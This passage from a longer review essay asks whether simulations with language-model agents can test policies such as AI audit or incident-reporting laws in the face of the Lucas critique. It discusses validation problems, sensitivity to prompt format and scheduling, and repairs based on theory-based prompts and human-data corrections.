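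Proponents of this view illustrate the difference between memorising and reasoning with two students of game theory. One remembers that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and always gives that answer. The other remembers that in an equilibrium each player's choice is the best response to the others', and can apply this definition to a game with different payoffs. If language models resemble the second student, they have a chance of coping with new rules. In the audit example, such an agent would have learned "comply if the cost is below p × f" rather than learning to react to fines alone.

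The paper's best evidence for the second student comes from a version of an experiment by Ryan Oprea. Participants chose between sure amounts of money and a set of 100 closed boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing. In one condition, choosing the boxes meant receiving the contents of a single random box. In the other, it meant receiving the average of all 100, which involves no risk. In both conditions, people overvalued sets with few prizes and undervalued sets with many. Oprea concluded that the difficulty of the problem, more than risk, caused these errors.

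Horton, Filippas and Manning gave similar problems to five language models, with personas that ranged from "very bad at math" to mathematical genius. The two conditions again produced similar answers. The three more capable models mostly gave the correct average, but they clearly showed the human pattern when the persona was bad at math. The researchers searched for published work from which the models could have learned this link and found none. They conclude that the models had probably learned a general relationship from many examples of people solving problems. They add that only new data from people could settle what Oprea's result means.

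A model trained on taxi journeys in New York provides evidence against this view. Given a start and a destination, it predicted the turns accurately, but the map implied by its predictions left out real streets and included invented ones. When the researchers introduced detours, its accuracy fell sharply. This is close to a Lucas critique of language models, with detours in place of a new policy. Horton, Filippas and Manning reply that an agent doesn't need the whole map if it can follow general instructions and gets regular updates about its surroundings. They add that models trained on a broad range of tasks tend to do better than narrow ones, and that nobody knows how far the problem affects the most capable models.

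### A minimum wage the employer never hears about

The experiment closest to a policy test, one of five in the paper, concerns a minimum wage. A language model plays an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwasher job. One has a year of experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour. The other has no experience and always asks for $13. Half of the scenarios have a minimum wage of $15, which raises any lower request to $15. Each of 43 models made the choice five times per scenario without further information and five times with a statement that the typical request for the job was $12.

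The minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by about $1.31 an hour when the prompt gave no typical wage, and by $1.98 when it did. The hired worker also had about one month more experience in the first case and three months more in the second. This makes sense because a minimum wage narrows the wage gap between the two applicants. With a $15 minimum, the employer saves less by hiring the less experienced one.

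The result matches the direction of a large field experiment. Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, randomly assigned minimum wages to firms that posted jobs on an online labour market. Firms with a minimum wage shifted towards more productive workers and paid higher wages to those they hired. But fewer of them hired anyone, and hours worked fell substantially. In an earlier version of the paper, Horton (2017) reports that 35% of nearly 122,000 openings without a minimum led to a hire, and that a $4 hourly minimum lowered this by about 2 percentage points. In some groups of low-paid jobs, hours fell by as much as 30%.

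The simulation could not have shown either of these effects. Its prompt ends with the instruction "You must fill this role" and includes nothing about the number of hours. The compulsory hire also guarantees much of the wage effect, as Horton, Filippas and Manning acknowledge, because every worker hired when the minimum wage applies earns at least $15.

Even the shift towards experience is weak evidence of reasoning about a policy, because the prompt shows the agent two applicants and two prices but never mentions a policy. It is easy to calculate what employers would have done in the same scenarios if each followed a fixed rule of thumb, such as paying up to a certain premium per hour for the experienced applicant and otherwise hiring the novice.

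| Employers | Rise in hourly wage | Rise in experience (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay up to $2 extra for experience | $2.17 | 0.33 |
| Pay up to $3 extra | $1.67 | 0.17 |
| Always hire the experienced applicant | $1.00 | 0 |
| Half pay up to $3 extra, half always hire experience | $1.33 | 0.08 |
| 43 language models, no typical wage stated | $1.31 | 0.08 |
| 43 language models, typical wage stated | $1.98 | 0.27 |

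A mixture of two rules, each a single line of code, reproduces the models' first set of averages almost exactly. A different mixture matches the second set just as closely. The models may well have reached their answers in a more sophisticated way, but the experiment can't distinguish them from the hard-coded agents they are supposed to improve on.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the simulated applicants differ only in whether they have a year's experience or none, while the clearest shift in the field was towards workers who had earned more in the past. Horton's online appendix reports no strong evidence that the minimum wage changed the chance of hiring somebody with any previous experience on the platform, but more than 90% of those hired already had such experience, so there was little room for a change.

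The employers in the field didn't know about the minimum wage either, so the simulation matches the experiment in that respect. But Lucas was concerned with rules that people know about and plan around. After the experiment, the platform announced a $3 minimum for everyone and imposed it about two and a half months later, which let Horton observe a change of regime. He found little evidence that employers hurried to hire low-wage workers before the deadline. Once the minimum applied, the published paper reports, employers posted far fewer of the jobs that it would have affected. A useful test of the reasoning argument would tell agents about the coming minimum and let them decide whether to post a job, when, and for how many hours. An agent that reasons like an economics student might wrongly predict a rush before the deadline.

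The effect of stating a typical wage suggests that when the prompt doesn't state one, a model may infer it from the applicants' requests. The minimum wage raises those requests, so it may also change what the model infers about the market. Horton, Filippas and Manning think human employers would probably do the same, and they treat the issue as one of how far any experiment generalises. For a policy test this is a serious practical problem, because a prompt that doubles the fine for an untested AI model might also lead the agent to infer that the regulator has become stricter in general. That inference would be wrong in the audit example, where the regulator checked half as often.

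Horton, Filippas and Manning compare their simulations to economic theory. They consider them useful for finding ideas and for trying out an experiment before paying for it, but say that results still need confirmation with people. They trust simulations most where researchers can write the mechanism as clear instructions, plenty of digital text covers the subject, and human data is available for a related task. A licensing scheme for advanced AI models may meet the first condition, but there is little text about how companies behave under one and little human data for comparison. In a separate 2025 paper, Manning and Horton set out a general method for building agents from theory and human data.

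### Taxes and elections in the LLM Economist

In the dishwasher experiment, the agent gives one answer to a single rule change. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which agents live with a policy, adjust to it and vote on who sets it. They say this mitigates the Lucas critique.

Their starting point is a real instance of the critique. Economists often calculate the best tax rate with a formula by Emmanuel Saez:

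rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

*G* is the value society places on extra income for the people who pay the tax, and *a* describes how incomes are distributed near the top. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1% more of each extra dollar. If *G* is 0, *a* is 2 and *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 67%. But *e* is estimated from data under the old tax rates, and people may respond differently under the new ones. If *e* is 0.5 at the higher rate, the best rate is 50%. Karten and colleagues therefore want a planner that keeps adjusting as people respond.

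The simulated economy has 100 workers, all played by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Each has a skill level drawn from American census data and a persona, such as a teacher who regards taxes as a civic duty or an entrepreneur who sees them as a punishment for success. At each step, every worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. A planner, also a language model, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner keeps the rates fixed for a "tax year" of 128 steps. The workers' scores stop improving after about 120 steps, so they have time to settle before the rates change.

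The planner's final tax schedule raised social welfare 93% above its level under the actual American rates for 2024. A schedule that the researchers found by searching near the planner's raised it by 114%. Social welfare here is the sum of the workers' scores, weighted towards those with low incomes. The researchers supplied the formula for the score, which rises with income after tax, falls with hours worked and, in this version, drops by a fixed penalty if the language model judges that the persona would be dissatisfied with its taxes.

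The workers change their behaviour when taxes change, so the first of the two claims holds in this simulation, partly because the prompts include instructions on what to do. In one example, the prompt says that the worker's score fell when it reduced its hours, so its hours are too low and it needs to increase them. An ordinary search algorithm could act on this advice. The adaptation to the new tax comes mainly from the researchers' formula, which plays the role of the deep parameters in a structural model, while the language model helps to find the choice that scores best under it. This is a legitimate response to Lucas, but macroeconomists already had it, and it depends on whether the formula describes real workers. Karten and colleagues use census data to set skills and incomes, but they don't compare the simulated workers' responses with those of people whose taxes changed.

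Karten and colleagues base their claim about the Lucas critique on a further version of the simulation, in which the workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep or replace the planner. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into office and kept their own scores well above the third's. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a planner had a good policy and drifted when one had a poor policy. Karten and colleagues argue that such turnover stabilises outcomes in the long run and answers the critique because the rules evolve with the economy, but the run with 100 workers doesn't look especially stable.

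More importantly, the elections don't address Lucas's objection. They let the policy rule, λ in his notation, change during the simulation, but his objection concerned θ(λ), the way behaviour depends on the rule. If the agents respond wrongly to a new tax schedule, a simulation that introduces a new schedule every year will repeat the error every year. The voters' choice of planner will also be wrong, since they vote based on how they fared.

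The simulation also leaves out the expectations that mattered most in Lucas's own examples. Its workers can't save, invest or learn a trade, so they have nothing to gain from guessing who will win the next election. A real entrepreneur who expects a tax cut next year may put off taking profits until then.

### Reasoning well and behaving like people

Karten and colleagues tried other language models in the same economy. Llama reached 90.0% of the maximum social welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. They take this as a sign that more advanced models optimise better. Better optimisation is an advantage when designing a tax, but it may not be when predicting the tax's effects, because real workers could be further from their best choice than any of these models.

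The experiment with the boxes has the same implication. By default, the more capable models gave the correct answer when people did not. The models resembled people most when the researchers told them to be bad at maths, and a researcher who had never seen the human results would have had little reason to choose that persona. Language models have since become much better at reasoning. A current model is therefore more likely to solve the audit example correctly, which may make it a poor stand-in for a company whose directors never ask about the audit rate. Studies that alter the payoffs for both people and models can measure these differences in behaviour directly.

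Different models also respond differently to the same situation. *Shachi* (2025) ran one simulated economy, with 100 agents over 240 months, on several widely used models. All of them produced visible movements in indicators such as output, unemployment and inflation, but the patterns differed from model to model. So although all of these models can adapt in the sense of the first claim, they can't all be right in the sense of the second.

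In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge five problems of this kind and argue that researchers can solve them. The first is a lack of diversity. In a game that rewards a player for picking a number exactly one below the opponent's, language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people spread their choices widely around a median of 17. A simulated industry with so little variation might comply with a rule all at once or not at all. The second is bias, by which they mean systematic errors about particular groups, and it can come from efforts to make models fairer. A model that avoids stereotypes may assume that half of all chief executives are women, although about 90% of those at the largest American companies are men.

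The third problem is sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user. Companies train their models to be helpful and agreeable, and Anthis and colleagues warn that such a model may simulate people who are too cooperative. This is an obvious risk when studying whether AI developers would evade a rule. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model for an expert's prediction of what people would do, instead of asking it to play one of them. The model can then use its reasoning to predict people's mistakes without having to make them itself.

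Anthis and colleagues consider the last two problems more fundamental. They call it alienness when a model matches human behaviour on the surface but produces it in a way no human would. In personality tests, for example, models reproduce the broad patterns but go wrong on individual questions. Generalisation is the problem of staying accurate in situations unlike those researchers have already studied, such as under a new AI rule. Better prompts may do a lot for the first three problems, but Anthis and colleagues doubt they would fully solve these two. They hope for progress from more capable models, a better understanding of how the models work, and repeated testing.

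The largest test they cite is encouraging. Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. After adjusting for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual results, compared with 0.84 for predictions by members of the public. Experts, where their forecasts were available, did about as well as GPT-4. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study doesn't show how GPT-4 performed on the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. The study also tested how people answer a survey after reading a message, which is quite different from how a company reorganises itself under a new law.

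For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and other exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They want researchers to publish a simulation's predictions alongside forecasts by human experts before the human data come in. For an AI law, researchers would record what the agents do under the new rule before it takes effect, then observe what the companies do.

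## The view that matching known behaviour does not validate a policy test

Some critics think that even a close match between simulated and real decisions would not show that a simulation is a valid test of a policy, because a language model is itself the kind of model that Lucas criticised.

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text. When texts describe how a company responded to a fine, the model learns which reactions tend to follow which descriptions. This is a reduced-form relationship with billions of coefficients instead of a handful, and nothing in the training separates the company's aims from the rules it faced. A researcher who tests a new law changes the prompt (x in Lucas's notation) but leaves the coefficients (θ) as they were. Economists in the 1970s did the same when they fed new values of x into equations whose θ came from the old regime.

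A model that reasons may also respond to a description of the new regime but, as in the audit example, a match with past behaviour is no evidence that it will respond correctly. Researchers often treat such a match as sufficient validation anyway. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate". Researchers compare a model's answers with people's on known tasks, and take a close match as justification for using the model in place of people.

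### One result with three explanations

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, describes the difficulty as a lack of identification. The same simulated outcome can come from recall of training data, compliance with the prompt, or real interaction among the agents, and any mixture of these may fit the observations equally well.

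Suppose a law requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents in a public register. A researcher simulates ten developers, and six report their incidents, which matches the 60% reporting rate in a country with such a law. The match could come from recall if the model had read that about 60% of companies obey similar duties. It could come from compliance with the prompt if six personas described companies that take the law seriously and four described companies that put speed first. It could also come from interaction if two developers always report, four report once they see two others in the register, and four never report.

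Now the legislature makes the register confidential, so that only the regulator can read it. If the earlier result came from recall, reporting rises to 80%, because the model's training data may include accounts of confidential schemes encouraging pilots to admit mistakes. If it came from agents acting out their personas, reporting stays the same. If it came from interaction, reporting falls to 20%, because the four developers that were waiting for others to report can no longer see whether anyone has.

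| What produced the result | Public register | Confidential register |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of training data | 60% | 80% |
| Compliance with the prompt | 60% | 60% |
| Interaction among agents | 60% | 20% |

The researcher can run the simulation with a confidential register to get a prediction, but the original match doesn't show whether real companies report for the same reason as the agents. If companies report because they watch one another, while the agents only follow their personas, the simulation will predict no change even though confidentiality would cause real reporting to collapse.

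### Evidence of recall and compliance

Researchers can at least find out what drives the agents, because they can examine and alter the parts of a simulation in ways that are impossible with a real industry. A dispute about an experiment called the naming game shows how. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose between options such as the letters F and J, and earn points when their choices match. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found that populations of agents settled on one option even though no agent could see the population, and they interpreted this as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

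In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might simply have learned from their training data how such games end. They showed the instructions to 14 language models and asked what the instructions resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

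Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that from each model's position, the game appeared to have a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to the option that first succeeded, different pairs would have settled on different options and the population would never have agreed. They also cited an experiment in which a small group of agents overturned an established convention by always choosing the less popular option. This should not happen if agents are reproducing a memorised ending.

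This is good evidence against simple recall, because the experiment changed a condition for which recall and interaction would lead to different results, but it is not evidence that people would behave the same way. Populations of one Llama model sometimes abandoned a convention without any determined minority, which Flint Ashery and colleagues describe as peculiar to particular models.

Few studies include a test of this kind. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. Six leading language models read the instructions the studies gave their agents and correctly guessed the study's purpose in 65.2% of cases. For strategic games and social dilemmas, the category closest to competition between AI developers, the figure was about 84%. In a pilot with older models, the overall figure was 50.8%, so the problem may be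 growing as models improve. A model that recognises an experiment doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge, but researchers usually can't rule out that it did.

The same audit found that about half of the prompts largely determined the outcome in advance. For example, one study of fake news instructed its agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors repeated five well-known experiments without such flaws, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

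Compliance with the prompt can even look like an answer to Lucas's critique. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) cites the critique and presents language model agents as a way to study how behaviour adapts during a pandemic. In its example, simulated people became less willing to isolate after the researchers added pandemic fatigue to the prompt, so the researchers had supplied the adaptation themselves. If they had left out fatigue, or if real people had become more careful instead, they could not have discovered the mistake from this exercise.

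### What a learner can recover about another regime

In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Wenli Xu states the argument mathematically and compares DSGE models with "world models", which are machine learning programs that learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

The first of two propositions is that, in a DSGE model, a few quantities, such as the capital stock and the latest interest rate, contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. A learner that works out these quantities from data can therefore forecast as well as the DSGE model itself, as long as the policy rule stays the same.

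The second proposition concerns a change of rule. Let x be the state of the economy, π(x) the action that the old rule prescribes in that state, and G(x, action) the economy's response. A learner that knows G can insert the action under the new rule, π′(x), and predict correctly. A learner that has only seen the old regime may have learned the combined relationship Γ(x) = G(x, π(x)) without separating its parts. Its error under the new rule is then the distance between

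G(x, π′(x)) and Γ(x).

In the audit example, G is the formula p × f / 10, and the combined relationship under the old regime is the analyst's trend line, 0.02 × f. The error is the 40 percentage points by which the analyst overestimated compliance.

Knowing G is enough only for quantities that earlier decisions have determined. When people look ahead, G changes with the rule. For instance, the number of testers a developer hires this year depends on how many audits it expects in later years. Xu concludes that a learner trained under one regime can't recover these decisions from data, and that somebody has to solve a structural model again under the new rule.

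Xu then measured prediction errors in simulated economies, where the true effect of a new rule is known. The learners, which included a small transformer (the type of network on which language models are built), predicted each economy's next state from its current state and the latest shocks. In the simplest economy, their errors under the old rule ranged from about 0.004 to 0.08 standard deviations. The table shows the transformer's errors under new rules, after training only on data from the old rule and after training on the same amount of data from a wide range of rules and shocks.

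| New rule | Trained on the old regime | Trained on many regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent public spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| A carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |

In the first four rows, the new rule pushes the economy into conditions that were absent from the learner's training. A tougher central bank keeps the economy closer to normal, so a learner trained only under the old regime does nearly as well as one trained more broadly. Training under a single regime therefore does the most harm when a reform changes conditions greatly, as the first licensing scheme for advanced AI models might.

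### Whether training on many regimes is enough

The second proposition concerns a learner trained on only one regime, so it doesn't show that a large language model, trained on text about many, must fail. If such a model has learned G from that varied text, the proposition implies that it can predict correctly, at least where decisions don't depend on expectations about the future. The right-hand column of the table suggests that varied training data helps a great deal.

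But the data behind that column were much better than text. Xu's regimes belonged to the same economy and differed in ways the experiment controlled. Real countries that audit often may also have faster courts and richer companies, so a model could attribute to audits an effect of the courts. The transformer also received every variable in every period, whereas people write far more about record fines than about companies that comply.

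The test rules also lay within the range of rules in the wide training data. The experiment therefore shows that having seen similar regimes helps, but doesn't show that a learner can extrapolate to a new kind of regime. Xu proposes a stricter test that withholds a whole band of regimes from training, but has not yet run it.

How far this matters for AI governance depends on what counts as similar. Language models are trained on a lot of text about licences for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. That may or may not help them predict how companies would respond if they needed a licence to train an AI model, a requirement they might avoid by moving their computing abroad. This is a question about companies, so propositions can't settle it, and neither can a model's ability to recite how other industries responded. The most informative evidence would come from rules that took effect after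 the model's training ended and differed in kind from earlier ones.

### Settings that decide the result

Even agents that respond correctly to a new rule can produce a wrong forecast if the program that runs the simulation is wrong. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the results can be dominated by choices researchers treat as technical details, such as the order in which agents act, what they know at the start and how they affect one another.

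In the reporting law example, the order in which developers decide can change the simulated effect of a reform. Suppose the agents respond to one another and each developer decides only once. If the two that always report go first, the four that wait for others will follow, and 60% report. If the four go first, they find an empty register and stay silent, so only 20% report. With a confidential register, 20% report in either order. The simulated effect of making the register confidential is therefore either a fall of 40 points or no change, depending on the order set by a loop in the code, which a published paper might not mention.

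Initial information matters because researchers usually introduce a new policy by describing it in every agent's prompt. Li and Tao object that the existence of information does not mean that people are aware of it. In reality, a small developer might hear about a reporting duty months after a large one with a legal department. A simulation in which every agent knows the law from the first day could badly overstate the law's early effect.

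If agents communicate freely, the program has to classify a sentence such as "we will cooperate fully with the regulator" as a plan, a public statement or the act of complying. A fixed menu of actions avoids this ambiguity, but more of the result then comes from the researchers' own rules, as in the insurance simulation by Yuan and colleagues. Li and Tao also warn against reducing a policy to a line in the prompt. If a policy raises the audit probability, the program should audit agents more often, not just inform them that audits are more frequent.

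Li and Tao recommend specifying the environment, the schedule, the flow of information and the consequences of each action separately, and changing one at a time. One objection is that this brings back the rigid rules that language models were supposed to replace. They reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and interfaces, where they are harder to find.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such choices matter. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. All personas described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Writing this description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph reduced cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents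 by 76 percentage points. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Changing how the program displayed the history of the game, however, had little effect. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on whether governments should regulate advanced AI exchanged posts on a social network. Changing the length of their memory or how often they were active made no significant difference. But a small change in who was connected to whom at the start raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 46% to 54%.

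Ye and colleagues point out that sensitivity to the network and sensitivity to the format have different implications. Real networks differ in who knows whom, so if a result depends on the network, a researcher can limit the claim to certain networks. The format used to describe a company, such as a bulleted list, is not a feature of any real company, so a result that depends on it is a product of the software. Ye and colleagues want policy claims to meet the highest standard of checking, across several models, and exploratory work to meet a lower one.

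### How researchers have checked their simulations

Most published simulations fall far short of that standard. The published version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), covers 35 papers in which language model agents interact. Subjective judgement was the main form of validation in 22 of them and the only form in 15. Some researchers had a language model judge the output of language models. Most studies relied on a single run.

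Roughly half of the papers included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But the comparison often had little to do with the simulation's purpose. For example, showing that agents write like people does little to support a study of how a feed algorithm changes what people share. Another common check was whether a simulation reproduced a well-known social pattern, such as the spread of fake news. This check is especially vulnerable to recall, since the model was probably trained on the research that made the pattern well known.

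Cost is part of the explanation. Larooij and Törnberg calculated that, at June 2025 prices, a modest simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 per run with the cheapest OpenAI model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, or $100,000 with the better model. One coder classified all 35 papers, and because the search ended in March 2025, the exact counts may not describe newer work. But *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, still finds no consensus on how to validate such simulations.

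### When a forecast is good enough

Defenders of simulations can reply that a forecast can be useful without identifying the mechanism behind what it predicts. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on a barometer without knowing how it works. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts this. It also acknowledges that some of the experimental results GPT-4 predicted successfully date from after its training ended, so it can't have memorised them.

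This reply is stronger than it may seem, because a treatment effect is a difference between two conditions, and a policy test must also predict a difference. If a simulator had correctly forecast the effects of thirty changes in fines, an official considering another change wouldn't need to know whether it worked by recall or by reasoning. But such a record supports only forecasts of similar changes. Thirty successes with fines under a public register would be weak evidence about fines under a confidential one, since agents driven by any of the three mechanisms might have produced them. The reply therefore holds for forecasts under existing rules and for reforms that resemble those in the simulator's record, but not for the first law of its kind.

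Another reply is that structural models also depend on untested assumptions. This is true, and the evidence on drifting parameters in DSGE models supports it. Xu makes a similar point about the structural model used as a benchmark, which can give wrong results that look certain and has to be trusted most where no data can check it. Critics therefore can't present structural models as a validated alternative. But their weakness doesn't validate simulations built on language models, and an economist can at least write down a suspect assumption in a structural model, change it and recalculate. That is harder with a language model, because many of its assumptions are buried in its coefficients.

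The comparison with structural models does justify using simulations to explore what might follow from different assumptions. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly describes them as most useful for finding patterns and generating hypotheses. A simulation of the reporting law might alert a regulator to the possibility that companies report only because they can see others doing so. The regulator could then ask companies about it, or keep the register public in one sector and compare reporting there with reporting in other sectors. For this purpose, the simulation doesn't have to be right about how far reporting would fall.

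## The view that theory and human data can repair the simulations

Simulation builders can accept most of this criticism and treat it as a list of repairs. Structural models may still work under new rules because they state people's aims, use estimated parameters and stay tied to data about real people. Language model agents usually lack these features, at least in a form that anyone can inspect, so some researchers try to add them. One way is to retrain the language model on records of past policies. A cheaper way is to leave the model unchanged and either base its instructions on economic theory or correct its answers with a small amount of human data.

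### Instructions taken from theory

A researcher who tries enough prompts will nearly always find one that matches the data, but that prompt may fail in other settings. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Suppose that people with $20 give between $6 and $9. An agent told to give a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them perfectly, but it cannot follow that instruction in a game with $5. An agent whose prompt reads "You are self-interested but fair" can play both games. The first prompt describes only a reduced-form relationship, a pattern observed in one setting, while fairness may be a deep parameter, a preference that stays the same when the setting changes.

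Manning and Horton use only prompts that express a theory of how people decide. They find the mixture of these prompts that best fits human data from one setting, then test it on human data from a different setting. They use the mixture to predict behaviour in settings with no data only if it passes this test.

Their main example is the game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which language models almost always chose 19 or 20. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 20. One who expects the opponent to do that asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on, so a request is a rough sign of how many steps ahead the player was thinking. About three quarters of 108 students asked for 17, 18 or 19. GPT-4o without special instructions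 asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts.

Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which describe a person who thinks a certain number of steps ahead. In the best mixture, 47% of the agents varied between one and three steps, 34% varied between zero and five, and 11% picked low numbers at random. The distance between the mixture's distribution of choices and the students' was 0.3 on a standard measure, compared with 2.7 for plain GPT-4o.

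Fitting one set of data is easy, though. A mixture of ten agents, each of which always picks its own fixed number, fits the students' choices perfectly. Arad and Rubinstein had also run two variants with different payoffs, in which students asked for 19 far more often. The fixed-number agents could not reproduce this shift and predicted worse than plain GPT-4o. The theory-based agents, still in the proportions fitted to the original game, reduced GPT-4o's error by 71% in one variant and 84% in the other.

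For their largest test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying six features of the original game, such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some, both players gain if they choose the same number, while in others only one of them can win. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited people online to play them. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 games, or about three people per game. The proportions of the different agents still came from the 108 students.

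They compared the agents with three main alternatives: plain GPT-4o, the Nash equilibrium, which is game theory's standard prediction, and the cognitive hierarchy model, an established theory in which players differ in how far ahead they think. The cognitive hierarchy model has one parameter, which Manning and Horton set to a value that had worked well in earlier experiments. The table shows how much more probability the theory-based agents gave, on average, than each alternative to the choices people made. It also includes a guess that treats every permitted number as equally likely.

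| Rival | Advantage of the theory-based agents |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 times |

The theory-based agents had a smaller advantage over the equal-odds guess than over their three main rivals, so all three rivals predicted worse than that guess. Beating those rivals is therefore less impressive than it sounds. But the agents also beat the equal-odds guess. The number they gave the highest probability matched the person's actual choice 24% of the time, compared with about 9% for a random guess.

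In a footnote, Manning and Horton suggest that such flexible agents are less susceptible to the Lucas critique, if they are susceptible at all. The experiment gives this some support, because the agents carried a way of thinking from one game to many others with different rules. But the players were told the rules, answered a question to check their understanding, and decided once. Unlike companies facing a new law, they had no time to learn from experience and no reason to wonder how long the rules would last. Manning and Horton guarantee their agents' accuracy only within the family of games they sampled, and they say that no statistical procedure can guarantee more without a correct causal model.

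The same method could be tried on the audit law. One candidate instruction might be "comply if testing costs less than the fine times the chance of an audit", and another "comply if testing costs less than a fifth of the fine". Estimating how many developers follow each requires data from a setting other than the old regime. Suppose that another country has the same costs and a fine of 20 million, but audits only one developer in ten, and that 25% of its developers comply. In that setting, 20% of agents given the first instruction would comply, and 40% of agents given the second, so three quarters of the developers must follow the first. For a fine of 40 million and an audit rate of one in ten, this mixture predicts a compliance rate of 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80, or 50%.

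This is the best case for the repair, because the second country supplies the variation that the first one lacked. The repair still works only if developers in both countries reason alike, and if those that ignore the audit rate continue to do so once the fine is large enough to justify consulting a lawyer.

### Correcting the answers with a human sample

A theory that fits the situation may not exist, or nobody may know how to put it into a prompt. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the language model's answers unconstrained and correct them afterwards. The model first makes many choices in the roles of different people. The researchers then compare some of these choices with those of real people and fit a correction that uses the model's choice and the features of the situation to estimate what a person would choose. Finally, they analyse the corrected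 choices with the usual statistical methods, as if people had made them.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this on a conjoint study, a survey that infers how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between hypothetical options. Respondents chose between four online stores with different delivery terms and one physical store. For one test product, the researchers kept the answers of 10% of the customers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer for the other 90%. They could check the results against the real answers of that 90%.

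An estimate using only Claude's raw choices had an average percentage error 0.11 higher than one using only the human 10%. Pooling the two without correction lowered the error by 8.4 relative to the human-only estimate, and using the corrected choices lowered it by 16.6. The correction helped, but Claude's uncorrected answers were about as informative as a small human sample, at least for this product.

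A side experiment bears on how researchers write personas. Claude's choice matched the individual customer's in 42.8% of tasks when the prompt contained no information about the customer. Including details such as age and education did not improve the match rate (42.4%), but including seven of the customer's own earlier choices raised it to 52.4%.

The second study is closer to a policy test. An online retailer added new features to its fast delivery options in some American regions but not in others. In the real experiment, the share of orders with same-day delivery fell by 0.60 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues fitted a correction on a tenth of the regions and used it to estimate the effect in the rest. Their preferred correction gives each simulated customer a weight, so that the weighted choices match the shares in each region. A more flexible alternative predicts every choice directly.

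| Source of the estimate | Change in same-day share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People, all regions | −0.60 ± 0.08 |
| People, the tenth used for the correction | −0.57 ± 0.27 |
| People, remaining regions | −0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Weighted agents, remaining regions | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Flexible correction, remaining regions | −0.39 ± 0.09 |

Human data from a tenth of the regions gave nearly the right answer, but with a wide margin of error. The weighted agents narrowed that margin. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, the margin does not account for the possibility that the correction has the wrong form, and the last row shows how much the form can matter. They also tried the easiest repair, putting each area's actual delivery shares into the prompt, but this produced a small increase in same-day delivery instead of a fall.

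### When the policy lies outside the sample

Zhang and colleagues fitted the correction on a tenth of the regions, including some with the new delivery features and some without. They therefore knew how people responded to the policy in a few places and used the agents to extend that knowledge to other places. This is useful if experiments are expensive, but it is a different task from predicting the response to a policy nobody has tried.

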